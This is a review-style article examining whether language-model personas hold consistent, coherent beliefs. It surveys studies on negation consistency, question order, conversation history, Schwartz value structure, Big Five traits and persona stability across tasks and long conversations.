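The test used 693 statements from 39 questionnaires, on subjects ranging from extroversion to immigration and the police. One was "Poor people often lack a competitive drive to get ahead." Shu and colleagues showed a model one statement at a time, asked whether it agreed, and allowed only yes or no. They then changed each question in four ways.

| Test | Change | Consistent response |
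|---|---|---|
| Option | The model must answer "True" or "False" | Same answer |
| Order | "No" comes before "Yes" in the instructions | Same answer |
| Direct negation | "Poor people do not lack a competitive drive to get ahead." | Opposite answer |
| Paraphrastic negation | "Poor people have a competitive drive to get ahead." | Opposite answer |

*Negation consistency* is the share of questions on which the model reverses its answer when the question is negated, so it equals 100% minus the contradiction rate on negated pairs. Random answers would score about 50%, and a model that always answers yes would score zero.

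Shu and colleagues dropped two of their 17 models from this part because they often failed to give a valid answer. Most of the other 15 kept the same answer more than 70% of the time when the answer options were swapped, but ten of them scored close to 50% or lower on negation. The five that did better were mostly larger models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only those two and Google's Flan-T5-XL reached 60% on all four tests.

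The models ran at temperature zero, where a fixed mixture of coherent characters would always give the majority character's answer and never contradict itself, so such a mixture can't explain the failures. If the wording instead affects which character answers, a persona prompt should help a lot.

Some of the failures may not be contradictions. A person who dislikes generalisations about the poor could reject all three statements about competitive drive. Another original statement was that an action can still be done even if it could harm an innocent person, and its paraphrastic negation was that such actions should be prohibited. Someone who thinks these actions are wrong but shouldn't be banned would reject both. The paraphrastic negations tend to be less exact opposites than the direct negations, which may be one reason every model scored lower on them.

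### Adding a persona

Shu and colleagues then repeated the test on ten models with persona prompts. The plainest was "You are a normal person." Six others each described one personality, such as an extrovert who is "outgoing, sociable, and energized by interactions with other people". The last listed 35 characteristics, which they hoped would settle the model's answers on most of the questionnaires.

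All of these prompts lowered average negation consistency, and the 35-trait prompt was among the worst. Shu and colleagues show the changes in a chart without average figures, so the size of the drop is hard to state. Consistency rose on some questionnaires about the assigned trait. The extrovert persona, for example, became more consistent about extroversion, but its prompt nearly gives the answer to one of the extroversion statements, "I enjoy expending energy and enjoy groups."

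This is evidence against the first prediction of the many-believers view, at least in its simple form, that any persona prompt makes a model more coherent. It is weaker evidence against the view itself, because the prompts didn't specify characters with settled opinions. Extroverts hold many different views of the police, so a model told to be an extrovert can still answer as many different people. The list of 35 traits is more specific, but it includes both "pacifistic" and "pro-military", so a model that played the character faithfully might well contradict itself.

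Vague prompts would explain why consistency didn't improve, but not why it fell. The fall may have little to do with personas. Extra text of any kind can change a model's answers, and Shu and colleagues had no control prompt of unrelated text. A role can also make a model worse at following instructions, as Ji and colleagues found, or more likely to answer yes. And if most of the ten models were already near chance without a persona, they had few stable answers for the prompt to change.

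The models are also old now, and all except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were small, with at most 13 billion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training). Within most model families, negation consistency rose with size, so a current model might respond to a persona prompt quite differently.

Nobody appears to have repeated the persona experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *What's the Difference?* (2025) reused the questions and persona prompts to examine the wording of the answers, but it did not measure negation consistency. With one combination of prompt and persona, 20% of the answers used words such as "partially" and "some" instead of a plain yes or no. Occasionally a model answered for the reader instead of itself, with phrases like "you believe". A test that accepts only one-word answers would miss both behaviors.

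### Opposites in newer models

Later studies of opposites within personas found more consistent answers. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) asked simulated people to rate themselves on 342 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "kind" and "unkind". A score near 1 meant they accepted one adjective and rejected the other, and each level of mismatch lowered the score by 0.125. The score was at least 0.75 on 83% of the pairs. The pair "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" scored only 0.309 because the simulated people read each word in a flattering way, which looks more like a wish to seem agreeable than contradictory beliefs.

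Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees whose profiles were in the prompt. Traits that correlated among the real employees generally correlated among the simulated ones too. The simulated employees tended to be more coherent than the real ones and used a narrower range of the scale. But on an overall score of similarity to the real data, the best language model (0.81) did no better than a statistical method that used only other employees' answers (0.82), so this kind of agreement is weak evidence of belief.

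Models also answer opposed statements inconsistently without a persona. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that included opposed statements such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with the other, whereas people who agree with one tend to reject the other. This bias was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear. It is still unknown whether recent models contradict themselves less often with a persona than without one.

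### The same statement in a different order

A persona with stable beliefs should also give the same answer when only the order of the questions changes. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this with a system called PERSIST in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). They had models rate 71 statements from 1 to 5, taken from two personality questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" traits and one on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models saw the statements one at a time in a single conversation, so their earlier answers stayed visible. The researchers repeated the full set in 250 random orders and set the temperature to zero, which left the order as the main source of variation.

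Order alone changed the answers. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 points. A model that answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability. It may be substantial for a safety-critical product, but it is modest evidence against stable beliefs, particularly because the study doesn't report how much one person's answers would vary under the same treatment. Its human figures describe differences between people. The larger models may also vary less partly because their scores lie closer to the ends of the scale, where there is less room to vary.

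A more recent study found smaller effects of order. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gave 75 personas an 18-item questionnaire five times, in a different order each time. Of 9,000 trait scores, 61% didn't change, and 78% changed by no more than a third of a point. Each score combined three items, so an average would move by a third of a point if one item shifted by one step. But rare answers are far less likely to appear in five runs than in 250.

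PERSIST also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Reasoning generally made the answers more variable. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification in each run and then follows it to a different conclusion. In most of the open models, the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer also rose, so a model can be more confident in an answer yet less likely to repeat it.

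Compared with the helpful assistant, a Buddhist monk persona gave significantly steadier answers and a persona with schizophrenia gave significantly more variable ones. Tosato and colleagues conclude that misaligned personas, meaning ones with traits developers would not want, vary more than the assistant does. Their detailed results support this for only one of the two misaligned personas, the one with schizophrenia. For the other, which had an antisocial personality, the extended version of their paper reports no significant difference in variability (*p* = 0.26).

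These differences fit the many-believers view fairly well, since a character with disordered thinking should waver more than a monk. They call for caution, though, because the published chart labels the disordered persona "depression" where the text has "schizophrenia", and a depressed character has less reason to be erratic. The monk also scored very low on traits such as manipulativeness, and answers near the bottom of a scale can't vary much.

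### When earlier answers stay visible

Tosato and colleagues also compared a single long conversation with fresh contexts. The order of the statements can't matter in fresh contexts, so they varied the wording instead, using 100 paraphrases of each statement. Keeping the conversation history made the answers much more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, and less variable in the four larger ones.

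*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that conversation history makes answers more consistent. The researchers gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire three times and counted the items that received the same score in every run. Between runs they changed one thing, such as the temperature, the instructions or the order of the options. When the order of the options changed, GPT-4-Turbo gave identical answers to 45% of items in fresh contexts and 91% in a continuous conversation.

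Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Most of the models in PERSIST's comparison were small, whereas Sandhan and colleagues tested only one with a published size below 50 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of items with identical scores in all three runs, first in fresh contexts and then with history.

| What changed between runs | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-405B |
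|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 40% → 24% | 88% → 94% | 46% → 58% |
| Instructions | 39% → 17% | 13% → 77% | 43% → 43% |
| Wording of items | 55% → 51% | 47% → 73% | 54% → 63% |

The two studies agree on the effect of rewording items, the change that PERSIST also tested. History made the small Llama slightly less consistent and the two large ones more consistent. This pattern did not always hold for other changes. With history, the small model became more consistent when the options changed order, and the largest became less consistent when the options were reworded.

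The designs also differ in how similar the runs were. Sandhan and colleagues kept the questions in the same order for all three runs of their main test, so each question could follow much the same conversation each time. To test how much models rely on their earlier answers, they replaced all of those answers with the neutral option, which the models hardly ever chose. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini-1.5-Flash then chose only the neutral option. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it more often than before but kept many of their usual answers. In a separate test that changed the order of the questions, the two GPT models kept stable personality profiles and the other two did not.

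Copying of this kind probably explains both results. A model that copies its earlier answers will keep runs alike if they begin alike, and will carry a difference forward if a change in wording or order makes them begin differently. In both cases, the model's consistency depends more on the text already in its context than on a settled opinion.

Answers that stay the same between runs may still contradict each other. Sandhan and colleagues compared models' answers on 38 pairs of statements with similar meanings and 73 pairs with opposed meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say." The models were consistent on the similar pairs but less so on the opposed ones. Contradictions within one conversation count even against the version of the many-believers view that treats each conversation as a separate believer.

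Sandhan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo playing 32 fictional characters from works such as *Harry Potter*. In fresh contexts, both models gave identical answers in all three runs to only about 35% of items. With history, the figures rose to 51% and 48%. Without a character or deliberate changes between runs, the same models had given identical answers to 87% and 84% of items in fresh contexts. Playing a character seems to have made these models less consistent, which agrees with Shu and colleagues' result, but the comparison is rough because the characters answered a different, 44-item questionnaire.

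History doesn't help every large model either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, gave identical answers to 64% of items in fresh contexts but only 14% with history. Sandhan and colleagues found that its approach varied unpredictably. It might look for a pattern the user expected, try to match its earlier answers, or choose the most common answer so far. They excluded the model from their main results, so their overall finding that history helps applies to models that don't reason at length.

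### Questions with a right answer

Characters can reasonably differ in their answers to personality questionnaires. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) instead used about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them on academic subjects such as mathematics, history and medicine. It tested five open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, under 41 personas that included "a biologist", "an old person" and no persona. The models answered every question under each persona in 48 settings, combining four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures.

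Guerra-Solano and Li took the questions each persona got right in at least one setting and calculated the share it missed in at least one other. The average was 53% for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, 58% for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 99% or higher for the two smallest models. Most of this inconsistency doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy differed by only about one percentage point on average between two settings, because the questions it got wrong only in the second were roughly balanced by those it got right only in the second.

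The measure is strict because a single miss in 48 settings makes a question count as unstable. With only 12 of the settings, the share of unstable questions for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 53% to 32%. Lucky guesses and answers in the wrong format also raise this share. Wrongly formatted answers made up 19% of the responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 0.1% of those from Qwen2.5-14B.

How the question was asked affected stability more than the wording of the persona prompt or the temperature did. Answers were less stable when the question asked for an explanation first than when it asked for the answer alone. They were least stable on mathematics and commonsense questions and most stable on history and cultural knowledge. Guerra-Solano and Li suggest this is because the training data contain relatively little mathematics and seldom spell out common sense. *Principled Personas* found a similar divide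 in accuracy. Expert personas improved accuracy or left it unchanged in history, but reduced it or failed to improve it in physics and engineering.

Personas based on race, religion or occupation gave answers about as unstable as those of a baseline group made up of "a human" and no persona. Expert personas were no more stable in their own fields. If a biologist persona had a stable set of beliefs, its answers about biology should have depended less on the phrasing of the question than an artist persona's did. This may be because a small model lacks the expert knowledge, whichever persona it plays.

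Prompt wording can also change which persona appears best. Guerra-Solano and Li found that, for every model, the most and least accurate personas in a stable setting differed from those in an unstable one. An experimenter who tried only one prompt format could therefore mistake an effect of the wording for a difference between personas.

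## Whether one persona's answers form a coherent set of values

Asking a persona a question and its negation tests one opinion at a time. If the persona has a coherent outlook, its opinions on different subjects should also fit together. People who care strongly about obeying rules, for example, rarely crave danger. Psychologists have measured which values tend to go together in people, and AI researchers use these measurements to check whether a model's answers as one persona could have come from one person.

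### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as abstract goals, such as safety or independence, that guide how people judge and act. His 1992 theory had ten values, and the refined version has 19. They form a circle, with compatible values near each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Self-direction (thinking and acting for oneself) is close to stimulation (seeking excitement and new experiences), and both conflict with conformity. More broadly, openness to change conflicts with conservation, which includes tradition, conformity and security, and self-enhancement, such as the pursuit of power, conflicts with self-transcendence, such as care for other people and nature. Researchers have tested the theory in nearly 100 countries.

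There is no right answer to how much somebody should value power, but a model's answers can still be tested for coherence by checking whether they correlate the way people's do. People who rate power highly tend to rate benevolence lower, and people who rate stimulation highly tend to rate self-direction highly too. If a model answered every question as a different character, chosen at random, its scores for stimulation and self-direction would be almost uncorrelated over many runs. If the correlations instead resemble those found in people, something must have stayed the same from one answer to the next.

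Average scores can't show whether a persona's answers form a coherent set of values. Most people rank caring for those close to them near the top and dominance over others near the bottom, so a model's averages could match this typical ranking even if no single run made sense as one person's answers.

### Five prompts and 53,472 people

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a questionnaire with 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to have a good time, and the model rates its similarity to that person from 1 to 6. The researchers put all 57 items in one prompt and told the model not to explain its ratings.

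They compared five versions of the instructions. The basic version had no persona. The other four told the model to answer as one of the following:

- someone with a given title and surname
- someone with a randomly chosen age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character the model had described in two or three sentences
- a person with one strong value, such as "obeying all rules and laws"

Rozen and colleagues call the last of these a *value anchor*. They took the anchors' wording from a different questionnaire so that the prompt didn't repeat the items. Each model answered 300 times with each prompt at temperature zero, and again at 0.7. The comparison group was 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

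To compare a model with these people, the researchers first calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across the 300 runs. They then drew a map with one point for each value, on which strongly correlated values lie close together and opposed values lie far apart. Human answers produce roughly the circle that the theory predicts. Finally, they shifted and rotated the model's map until it fitted the human map as closely as possible, and measured how far apart each value's two positions were:

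distance from the human map = sum over the 19 values of (gap between the two positions)²

Zero would mean identical maps. The distances at temperature zero were:

| Model | No persona | Value anchor | Demographics | Self-written character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
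| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | 0.16 | – | 0.31 | 0.23 |

At the lower temperature, the value anchor prompt came closest to the human map in every model. It usually did at the higher temperature too, but GPT-4 did equally well with characters it wrote itself, and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographics. The average ranking of the values depended much less on the prompt, and its correlation with the human ranking exceeded 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt.

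Rozen and colleagues conclude that suitable prompts can make a model produce a population of individuals who each have coherent priorities, but that the model itself is not such an individual. This is close to the many-believers view. However, the scores without a persona are weak evidence that the model itself lacks coherent priorities. Correlations depend on differences between respondents, and a model that answers the same prompt 300 times at temperature zero may hardly vary. With no persona, Gemma 2 27B gave some values exactly the same score in every run, so the researchers couldn't calculate its correlations. They couldn't have calculated them for a believer with perfectly settled values either. Rozen and colleagues report that the basic prompt tended to produce either almost no variation or conflicting answers to items about the same value, and only the conflicting answers are a sign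 of incoherence.

Some of GPT-4's drop from 0.92 to 0.23 therefore comes from giving the model different people to play, so the drop doesn't mean that the anchor removed three quarters of the model's contradictions. The anchors create especially varied people because they cover every part of the circle, whereas readers can infer little about somebody's values from a surname. The 300 runs used at most 40 different prompts, and so at most 40 different people, because there are only 20 anchors (the 19 values and animal welfare) and the questionnaire has a male and a female version.

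### What one value does to the other 18

Rozen and colleagues also examined how an anchor changed the rest of a model's answers. They arranged the 19 values in their order around the circle, plotted the model's scores for each anchor with the anchored value at position zero, and averaged the curves. The anchored value had the highest score, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and the scores fell towards the far side of the circle, roughly in the shape of a sine wave. Five of the six models showed this pattern clearly, the exception being Gemma 2 9B.

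The peak is at the value the prompt describes, so it shows only persona fidelity, and the rest of the curve is more interesting. A prompt about obeying all rules and laws doesn't mention adventure, pleasure or independence, yet the model lowers its scores for values that conflict with obedience and raises those for values that go with it. This modestly supports the prediction that a persona will accept the unstated consequences of its beliefs. The support is modest partly because the curve averages over all the anchors, which could hide some personas whose answers make little sense.

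### Other explanations for the circle

With all 57 items in one context, the model could copy its earlier ratings. Rozen and colleagues also gave the two Llama models the items one after another. The distances with value anchors barely changed, staying at 0.18 for the smaller model and rising from 0.10 to 0.14 for the larger. But they describe asking the questions in sequence, not in fresh contexts, so the earlier answers were probably still visible. The result could therefore be explained equally well by a coherent persona or by the model keeping its answers consistent within a conversation.

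Matching the human map of values is also different from being logically consistent. A person can prize both tradition and adventure without contradiction, and a model that played many such people well would move away from the human map. A persona with typical values could also contradict itself about a particular case of lying or theft without affecting the map. Psychologists often explain the map's circular shape by people's desire to be consistent in their motives, which is a reason to treat a match as a sign of coherence, but a match can't replace a contradiction rate.

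The most serious alternative explanation is that the answers follow a stereotype, since a person who obeys all rules is a familiar type. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, tested whether models recognise what a questionnaire is measuring and answer accordingly. They gave eight open models a 40-item values questionnaire and also measured how likely the models were to produce various replies to real requests for advice or conversation. Earlier work with 681 people had established which values each reply expressed.

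On the questionnaire, the value an item measured accounted for 53% of the variation in a model's scores, compared with about 23% if the items had been grouped at random. In the realistic situations, it accounted for about 4%, the same as random grouping. The models were fairly good at naming the value behind a questionnaire item but close to chance at naming the value behind a realistic reply.

Song and colleagues then assigned personas such as an elderly or a right-wing person. On the questionnaire, seven models shifted their values in the same direction as the corresponding group of real Europeans in 62 of 80 comparisons, but the average shift was about three times as large as the human difference. In the realistic situations, the direction matched in 40 of 80 comparisons, as expected by chance. One would expect this pattern if the models knew the stereotypes and applied them whenever a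 question made the relevant value obvious.

This may not be the whole explanation. The probability of a reply depends on its length and wording as well as the values it expresses, which could hide a real pattern. Comparing the same reply's probability with and without a persona largely avoids this problem. But Song and colleagues used only demographic personas, which also fitted the human map less well than value anchors did in most of Rozen and colleagues' tests. Nobody knows whether a value anchor would affect realistic replies more consistently.

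### Values and behaviour in separate questionnaires

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, each questionnaire separately so that they couldn't copy their answers from one to another. Each prompt described one value from the older list of ten, such as power, in a sentence and told the model to imagine being a person who greatly values it.

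The models again produced a human-like circle. On a similarity score where 100 is a perfect match with the human map, they scored between 71 and 88, depending on the model and on how the researchers mixed the ten personas into a population. The mixture with the highest average score used the model without any value prompt to represent the 53% of people who have no dominant value.

Yehudai and colleagues then gave the same personas five questionnaires about behaviour and personality, on matters such as charitable giving and everyday habits. They correlated each value with each behaviour and compared the resulting table with one from human studies. The average correlation between the two tables ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 across models. The match was best for a game about keeping or giving away money (0.78 on average) and worst for a questionnaire about helping others (0.39), where the correlation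 for Llama-3-8B was slightly below zero.

The value and behaviour answers had only the persona prompt in common, so the model must have drawn on that prompt both times. Some of the behaviour answers required little inference, because the description of universalism mentions environmental protection, the description of tradition mentions religion, and the donation questionnaire asks about environmental and religious organisations. In another test, which used yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality, full descriptions of opposite values produced opposite patterns of agreement. These patterns were less consistent when the prompt only named the value.

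A stricter version replaced the description with a values questionnaire that a persona had already filled in. The model had to work out from those ratings what kind of person it was playing and how that person would behave. The average match with the human pattern fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but results varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as before (0.68, compared with 0.66 from the description), while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. For at least some models, a list of opinions is enough to produce fitting answers on other subjects, even when the prompt doesn't name the underlying value. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states, and they mostly measure behaviour through statements about it.

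### After a change of topic

If the persona is what holds the beliefs, its values should stay the same after a conversation about something unrelated. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 21 models, all now old. The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, such as Gandhi and Marilyn Monroe. Each persona had a short conversation about a joke, a poem, chess, grammar or the Battle of Hastings, with a second copy of the model acting as the user. The researchers then asked each of 40 questionnaire items in a separate copy of the conversation, so the personas couldn't see their earlier ratings. This removes the main weakness of Rozen and colleagues' design.

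Kovač and colleagues measured stability in two ways. *Rank-order stability* compares personas with one another, for example by checking whether Gandalf values tradition more than Gollum does both after a chat about chess and after a joke. *Within-person stability* compares one persona's values, for example by checking whether Gandalf puts benevolence above power both times. Both are correlations, so a score of 1 means the order never changes.

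The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of only 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and about 0.50 for the real people. Human studies found 0.57 for children between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 for adults between 20 and 28. People's relative values therefore changed less over a period of years than the models' did when the topic changed. This is evidence against the view that the persona holds the beliefs, at least in models of that generation, because a game of chess gives Gandalf no new information about tradition. It isn't evidence against the view that the conversation holds them, since each topic was a separate conversation.

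Within-person stability was much higher. Mixtral scored 0.84 without a persona and somewhat less when it played the Tolkien characters. That small drop also counts against the prediction that personas increase consistency, though Kovač and colleagues made the comparison in only one model. High within-person stability doesn't show that the characters had distinct values. If every character puts benevolence above power, each will look stable even when the model no longer plays Gandalf differently from Gollum.

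This seems to be what happened as the conversations grew longer. Over 43 messages, rank-order stability fell to about 0.15 while within-person stability held steady, and the characters' values moved closer to those the model expressed with no persona. So a persona can keep a coherent set of values even as it stops matching the persona in the prompt. The same group's later *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* checks for both the circular structure and rank-order stability, which is sensible because a model could pass one check and fail the other.

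### Personality traits fit together less well

Most personality questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In people these traits are largely separate, so knowing that somebody is outgoing doesn't help much in predicting whether they are tidy. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had models answer as a wide range of personas and found that the answers didn't divide into the five human traits.

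Answers to items about the same trait can still be consistent. Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models personas and measured this consistency with *Cronbach's alpha*, which is near 1 when answers to the items for a trait rise and fall together. The averages for the five traits were between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as for people. The two findings are compatible, because a persona that rates itself highly on every admirable quality will answer consistently within each trait without distinguishing between the traits.

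*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so they were practically one trait, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. A comparison of models before and after the second phase of training suggested that this training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. These results concern differences between models, so they don't show that one model's personas lack structure, but they raise the possibility that apparent coherence is often just a preference for socially desirable answers.

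That preference can't fully explain the circle of values. If niceness were the only thing that varied between personas, the values would lie roughly along a line from benevolence to power. A circle needs a second difference, such as the one between rule-followers and adventurers, who can be equally nice.

The structure of a persona's answers may also depend on the order of the questions. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) had GPT-4o play American and Chinese-American personas and answer a 50-item personality questionnaire in different orders. Yuan examined the pattern of correlations within each run rather than averages across many runs. When question order varied between runs, results based on these correlations fell by 42%, compared with 21% for results based on ordinary trait scores. When the runs shared an order, results based on the correlations recovered to 84%, compared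 with 76% for trait scores. Yuan concludes that the pattern of correlations is not an intrinsic property of the persona. This may be too strong a conclusion from a test of one model and two kinds of persona, but the results are what one would expect if each answer depended partly on the answers just before it.

### Why the same persona can fail on negation

Human-like correlations seem hard to reconcile with Shu and colleagues' finding that personas made models less likely to reverse their answers when a question was negated. One reason both can occur is that every item on the values questionnaire describes a person to whom something is important, never unimportant, so a model that agrees too readily has no opportunity to contradict itself.

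This bias is large. For the opposed statements that Meyer and colleagues used, the correlation between agreeing with one kind and agreeing with the other was 0.61 to 0.81 among models, depending on the trait, and −0.69 to −0.82 among almost 21,000 people.

The usual way of scoring values also hides this bias. Suppose one persona rates benevolence 6 and power 4, and another, less inclined to agree, rates them 5 and 3. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their answers, because what matters is how important each value is relative to the others. Both personas then score +1 for benevolence and −1 for power. In a yes-or-no test, though, the first persona's readiness to agree could lead it to contradict itself.

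Correlations can also stay high despite many individual mistakes, because random errors partly cancel when each value score averages three items and each correlation uses up to 300 runs. Negation consistency, by contrast, counts every failed pair. The personas differed too, in that Rozen and colleagues' anchors named a value that bears on all the others, whereas most of Shu and colleagues' prompts left many opinions open.

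A combined experiment would give each anchored persona the ordinary items and their negations in fresh contexts. The anchors for the incongruous personas could combine values from opposite sides of the circle, as in a devout thrill-seeker.

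## Repeated runs, different tasks and long conversations

A persona with settled beliefs should express the same beliefs in an essay and a questionnaire, and both early and late in a conversation. Several studies test this by keeping the persona fixed and varying the task or the point in the conversation. Most check whether the answers still match the persona's description (persona fidelity), but few check whether the answers agree with one another.

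### The same persona in five kinds of task

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens and colleagues gave five models personas from four categories: happiness, occupation, personality and political stance. Each persona answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and took part in single-turn and multi-turn conversations. The researchers repeated the tasks and examined both the trait the prompt assigned and traits it left open, such as whether an economist comes across as an extrovert.

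They measured consistency with *entropy*, which describes how widely a set of outputs is spread over the possible categories, such as left-wing and right-wing. If *p* is the share of outputs in a category, then:

entropy = −(sum over the categories of *p* × log *p*)

Entropy is 0 when every output falls into the same category, so a lower score means a more consistent persona. With two categories and logarithms to base 2, a 99/1 split scores 0.08, an 80/20 split scores 0.72 and an even split scores 1. The scale also depends on the number of categories, so these figures are only a rough guide to the paper's scores.

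On a measure where higher scores mean more variation, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.07 on happiness when the prompt assigned a level of happiness, and 0.40 on politics when it assigned a political stance. The model scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on politics when the prompt assigned something other than politics.

If a prompt says only that the speaker is an economist, the model can base the speaker's politics on a stereotype of economists or on the politics it tends to express without a persona. A strong stereotype or default will make the output consistent even though the prompt didn't specify any politics. Llama's scores suggest that neither was strong enough to make its politics consistent.

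This doesn't count against the many-believers view. Like Shu and colleagues' extrovert prompt, a prompt about happiness doesn't specify most opinions, so the model may play a different voter each time, each with coherent politics. Entropy can't show whether each voter's politics are coherent, because it compares the overall slant of separate outputs, not the claims within one essay. The low score on happiness isn't strong evidence of coherence either, since a cheerful tone is easy to keep up and commits the speaker to few other opinions.

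### How much of the variation is due to the persona

Another way to measure stability is to work out how much of the variation in many scores comes from each source. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or had no persona. In each of 3,473 single-turn conversations, a model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then read the workday descriptions without seeing the persona prompts and filled in the observer's version of the questionnaire. On a sample of 20 descriptions, their ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

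The researchers wrote each persona prompt in three ways and repeated each combination of model, persona and prompt 50 times. They then treated every score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of persona + effect of model + effect of prompt wording + remainder

The remainder is whatever the other terms don't explain, including differences between identical runs. Dividing the variance of each part by the total gives its share:

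| Source of variation | Self-reports | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Prompt wording | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Remainder | 6.8% | 7.2% |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues conclude that personas are very stable across separate conversations, a more favourable result than Tosato and colleagues' finding that the order of the questions alone changes a persona's answers. But the share of variation that persona explains depends heavily on which personas the researchers chose. Self-reports averaged 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. The published averages and spreads imply that persona would explain about 98% of the variation if the study had included only the low and high personas in equal numbers. With only the moderate and high personas, it would explain about 71%, even though neither persona would be any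 less stable.

The small share for prompt wording is also misleading. The moderate persona's average self-report was 21.1 when the prompt described its symptoms in words and 15.1 when it gave them as ratings on a seven-point scale, a large difference for prompts meant to be equivalent. The difference hardly shows in the table, partly because the personas' scores are so far apart and partly because the rating format slightly raised the high persona's score. The calculation assumes that a change in wording shifts every persona's score by the same amount, so opposite shifts are counted in the remainder.

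### Steadier than people

People repeat their answers less reliably. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed about 76,000 pairs of answers people gave to the same questions on two occasions. After allowing for each question's average answer, about 38% of the variation in a single answer was transient. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 7% remainder for ADHD personas, because a 12-item total averages out some of the noise in single answers.

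In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as those people. The attributes explained about 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, and they produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Repeated runs of the same persona added only 12% as much variation as the attributes left unexplained in the real people's answers.

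The way the models reached this stability is a reason to doubt that it reflects beliefs. Their answers depended mainly on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute from the prompt, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. A respondent who answers each question from the closest attribute can give the same answers every time without comparing one opinion with another.

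An ADHD questionnaire total has a similar weakness as a measure of coherence, because a persona could score 18 on two different days by reporting different symptoms. Even identical answers to every item may be wrong for the character. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30% of the combinations of questionnaire item and test condition produced the same score in all 50 runs, yet the personas' overall scores were higher than the published scores of the patients they were based on.

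*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found more direct evidence that answers can converge while fitting together less well. It compared 50 models' answers to 1,310 questionnaire items and found that asking the models to simulate a human reduced the variance between their answers by about 61%. But the items on which the models converged most also tended to lose more of their connection to the main trait the questionnaire measured. This comparison is between models, so it doesn't show that one model's persona becomes less coherent as it becomes more repeatable.

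### What fades over eighteen turns

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, in which a second model listened and asked simple, neutral questions. They measured the persona after turns 6, 12 and 18.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 → 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 → 18 |
|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | 28.2 → 28.4 | 17.5 → 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | 16.8 → 16.8 | 13.2 → 10.8 |
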